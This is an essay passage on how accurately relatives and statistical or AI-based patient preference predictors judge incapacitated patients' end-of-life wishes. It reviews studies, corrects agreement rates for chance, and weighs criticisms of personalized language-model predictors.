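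*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review of studies about dementia and other loss of mental capacity, found similar results, with agreement ranging from 33% to 100% and a median of 71%. Its evidence about talking beforehand is more mixed. In one study of 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate, and in another, surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about their values.

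Feeling confident that you know someone's wishes is only a weak guide to whether you do. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared what 667 people over 50 in Switzerland believed about their partners' wishes with what the partners had said. More than 80% thought they knew these wishes rather well or very well, but the share who were right ranged from 35% to 81%, depending on the question. Confident people did somewhat better. People were worst at judging how much it mattered to their partner to choose where to die, and 42% got even the general direction wrong. This should worry the siblings, because their question is also about place.

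High percentages can also flatter surrogates. A separate study of imaginary strokes, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 pairs whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug. The surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who answered "yes" for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time. The researchers therefore also calculated

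κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the actual agreement and c is the agreement to expect if the surrogates' answers had nothing to do with their own patients. Here p is 0.96 and c is about 0.951, so κ is only 0.18. In one of the other cases it was −0.02, which is no better than chance. The Swiss figures show something similar. Partners were right 81% of the time about life-prolonging treatment with little hope of recovery, but about 95% of people said they would refuse it.

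*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* goes further and claims that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. That is too strong as a general statement, since the 2006 review found 68% agreement and didn't report that guessing would have done as well. The paper also notes that about 30% of patients change their preferences unpredictably. Some of the surrogates' apparent errors may therefore come from patients changing their minds, and even a correct guess about someone's old wishes could miss their later ones.

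Surrogates' own views also affect their choices. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates wanted to respect their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside, and suggested that some errors reflect surrogates' own attitudes to risk. In *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients*, 52% of relatives chose prolonging life as a priority, compared with 37% of patients, and 65% chose independence in daily life, compared with 88% of patients. If relatives mostly err in the same direction, consulting several of them won't cancel out the errors.

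### Predicting what the patient would have chosen

A simple rule may predict a patient's wishes as well as a relative or other surrogate does. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) uses surveys of the American public to construct one. The rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will refuse it otherwise. In the cases where both could be compared, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time. These cases were probably easier than average, which would explain why the surrogates did better than their average of 68%.

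Two equally accurate methods can make mistakes about different patients. Suppose 78 of 100 patients with the same condition would refuse treatment and 22 would want it. A rule that always predicts refusal is right about the 78 and wrong about all 22. Surrogates who are right about 78% of each group also get 78 patients right in total, but they recognise about 17 of the 22 who want treatment. A hospital might reasonably prefer the surrogates, because nobody can correct a wrong prediction after it has led to a patient's death. The case for the surrogates could weaken if most of their mistakes prolonged the lives of patients who didn't want that.

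Later predictors use more information about the patient. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation. It compared three models, one trained on demographic facts, one on data that hospital records would probably contain, and one on more detailed information about personal preferences. All three predicted people's choices more accurately than their partners did, and the best accuracy was 70.6%. In Meier and colleagues' sample, which comes from the same survey programme, 63% wanted resuscitation. Answering "yes" for everyone might therefore be only several percentage points less accurate than the best model.

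Some critics say that using statistics about similar people to predict a patient's preferences doesn't respect the patient's autonomy, even when the prediction is correct, because the patient's own reasons play no part in it. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) responds by proposing a language model that would be further trained on material such as the patient's own emails, posts and medical records. Relatives could consult its prediction.

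In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that training a model on a patient's writing doesn't solve the problem. If the writing shows what he wanted, his family should read it directly, since training a model on it removes the date, the audience and any sign that he was joking. Otherwise, the model relies on general patterns while still sounding like him. Marchegiani would prefer a search tool that finds relevant statements and displays them word for word, with their source and context, so that relatives and doctors can judge them.

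This is a strong objection to an imitation of the patient's voice, which could persuade a grieving family that he had spoken. It is a weaker objection to prediction in general. A person's records may contain hundreds of weak clues about how he felt about risk, pain and dependence. Relatives would have to combine them in their heads, which Dawes's human judges did badly. The search tool might still be safer, because relatives can see when it has found nothing useful.

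Testing can't fully settle which method is best. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a patient who dies can't confirm that doctors chose what he wanted, and one who recovers may no longer want what he wanted before. The paper recommends comparing methods on people who can still answer, including some who are close to losing that ability. This is a sensible way to choose between relying on a relative and relying on a predictor, but it assumes that people's answers about imaginary illnesses match what they would want in real ones.

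Most people seem willing to have such a tool involved. In a survey of 1,169 people cited in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025), 79% supported including a predictor in decisions about their own care and 15% opposed it. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates liked the idea, but surrogates generally wanted to keep control. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they based decisions on what was best for the patient, not what the patient would have chosen. A more accurate predictor would not change their minds, because they reject the moral claim behind substituted judgment.

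*Patient preference predictors revisited* (Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues, 2025) reports that no hospital had put a predictor into regular use by late 2025, and attributes this more to the design of the tools than to the ethical objections. Developers have tried to reproduce an advance directive, with a few general preferences that are supposed to apply in every situation. But doctors treating a severe brain injury have to make a series of urgent decisions with the family as the patient's condition changes.

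Shalowitz and colleagues ask whether it matters more which decision gets made or who makes it. They suggest that people could say, while they are well, whether they want a relative or a predictor to decide. The widower did something like this when he asked his daughter for a promise. His request is better evidence of what he wanted than any figure for men of his age, but he made it ten years ago, before he had fallen or she had cut her hours. It also doesn't show whether he wanted to stay at home whatever happened or wanted his daughter to decide.
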